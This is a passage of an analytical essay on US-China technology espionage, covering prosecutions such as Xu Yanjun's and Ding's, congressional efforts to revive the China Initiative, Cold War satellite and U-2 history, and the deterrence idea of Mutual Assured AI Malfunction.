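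There is evidence of over-enforcement, but the spying was also real. The China Initiative's strongest case was against Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security who tried to obtain jet engine technology from GE Aviation. Belgium extradited him in 2018, and an American jury convicted him of economic espionage in 2021. Because he was an intelligence officer, prosecutors did not have to infer his link to the Chinese government from a business plan or a job application.

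One rival explanation is that American policy hardened because China really was stealing on a large scale, and its supporters can cite the cases of Xu and the five army officers. On this view, officials were learning from good evidence, and exposure merely told the public what officials already knew. The claim about officials is hard to dispute, because Chinese state agencies have plainly stolen American technology for years.

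But the theft does not establish Beijing's wider aims, and on this account the AI cases should have had little effect on American views. An official who was already 95% sure of a state programme after Xu's conviction should have become only slightly more sure on hearing about Ding, even before the judge threw out Ding's espionage convictions. The AI cases mostly showed weaker ties to the Chinese state than the older ones, so accurate evidence from them can explain only a small part of any further hardening in 2026.

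### If policy was hardening anyway

Some of the main measures, including the 2022 chip controls and the law behind the Ding sanctions, came before the cases that might seem to have prompted them. The attempts to revive the China Initiative are a slightly better test, because Congress made them repeatedly, both before and after the Ding verdict.

In September 2024 the House voted 237 to 180 to restart the programme as the "CCP Initiative", named after the Chinese Communist Party. The bill was one of 25 aimed at China that the House passed that week, shortly before an election. McKenzie reports that most of the 23 Democrats who supported it were in competitive districts. The Senate did not take up the bill.

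A year later, Republicans put similar instructions into the committee report for a spending bill, but the House dropped them after civil rights groups objected, according to Samson (2026), in *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*. The House did so in January 2026, about two weeks before the jury convicted Ding. In March, the House Judiciary Committee voted 14 to 9 to approve a new version of the 2024 bill, the Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act.

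Elections and party control explain the votes at least as well as the conviction does, although the first three months of 2026, viewed alone, could suggest that the conviction revived the idea. Gooden had introduced the new bill in February 2025, and the House had passed the old one before Ding's case reached trial. The new bill has been on the House calendar since June, and the acquittal in August is not known to have changed its prospects.

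This explanation works less well for specific events. A general mood of suspicion in Washington does not explain why the State Department chose MiraclePlus over other Beijing investors, or why the trend reversed for a while with the 2015 agreement. Officials may have wanted tougher measures all along but still needed a case to decide whom to punish and when.

### Can spying steady a rivalry?

Some people argue that spying makes a rivalry safer, because each side can check its fears against what the other is doing. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that it had only a few. Lyndon Johnson said in 1967 that before the satellites, the United States had been building things it did not need and harbouring needless fears. In 1972, the two governments promised not to interfere with each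 other's "national technical means" of checking arms agreements, a term that covered spy satellites.

The U-2 affair may be the best historical evidence that exposure can do damage beyond the spying itself. American U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956, and the flights helped convince Dwight Eisenhower that Soviet forces were weaker than his critics claimed. Soviet radar tracked the planes from the beginning, but Moscow complained only in private, since a public protest would have shown that it could not stop them. In May 1960 it shot one down, and the affair wrecked a summit in Paris two weeks later. Soviet leaders had known about the flights for almost four years, so the damage came from the shooting-down, the publicity and Eisenhower's refusal to apologise.

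*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence between AI powers that depends on spying. They expect that a state would sabotage a rival's project if it saw that the rival was close to building dominant AI, by hacking if possible and by attacking data centres if necessary. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from racing for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Governments would need spies because they cannot threaten a project they do not know about.

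One objection is that spies may not see enough. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold has argued that intelligence agencies would struggle to tell how close a rival was to a breakthrough. A better training method may not be visible from outside, unlike missile silos, which satellites can count. Hendrycks and his co-authors can reply that a huge data centre is hard to hide and that many people work on a frontier model. That makes it easier to track a rival's hardware, but helps much less with detecting new methods.

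False alarms are another danger. Suppose, with an invented number, that an agency has a 1% chance each month of wrongly concluding that its rival is about to achieve dominance. The chance of at least one false alarm in five years is

1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45%

Officials would presumably double-check before attacking a data centre, but under the theory they would have to act quickly, and the rival would have good reason to deny having such a project whether or not it had one.

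A satellite also cannot steal or break what it photographs, but a hacker inside a laboratory's network might do either, so the laboratory has good reason to throw the intruder out. Security measures that keep out thieves also keep out observers. Hendrycks and his co-authors want model weights protected from terrorists and other rogue actors, so they would need laboratories to be secure enough to stop a criminal gang but not a foreign intelligence service. That may be possible, since states have better hackers than gangs do, but companies are unlikely to stop improving their security at that point.

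Deterrence also requires the rival to know, at least roughly, that someone is watching. A government could convey this privately, as Moscow did with its early complaints about the U-2. If a company or newspaper revealed the spying first, officials in the watched country would have to explain to their public why they had tolerated foreign spies in a laboratory they call vital to national security.
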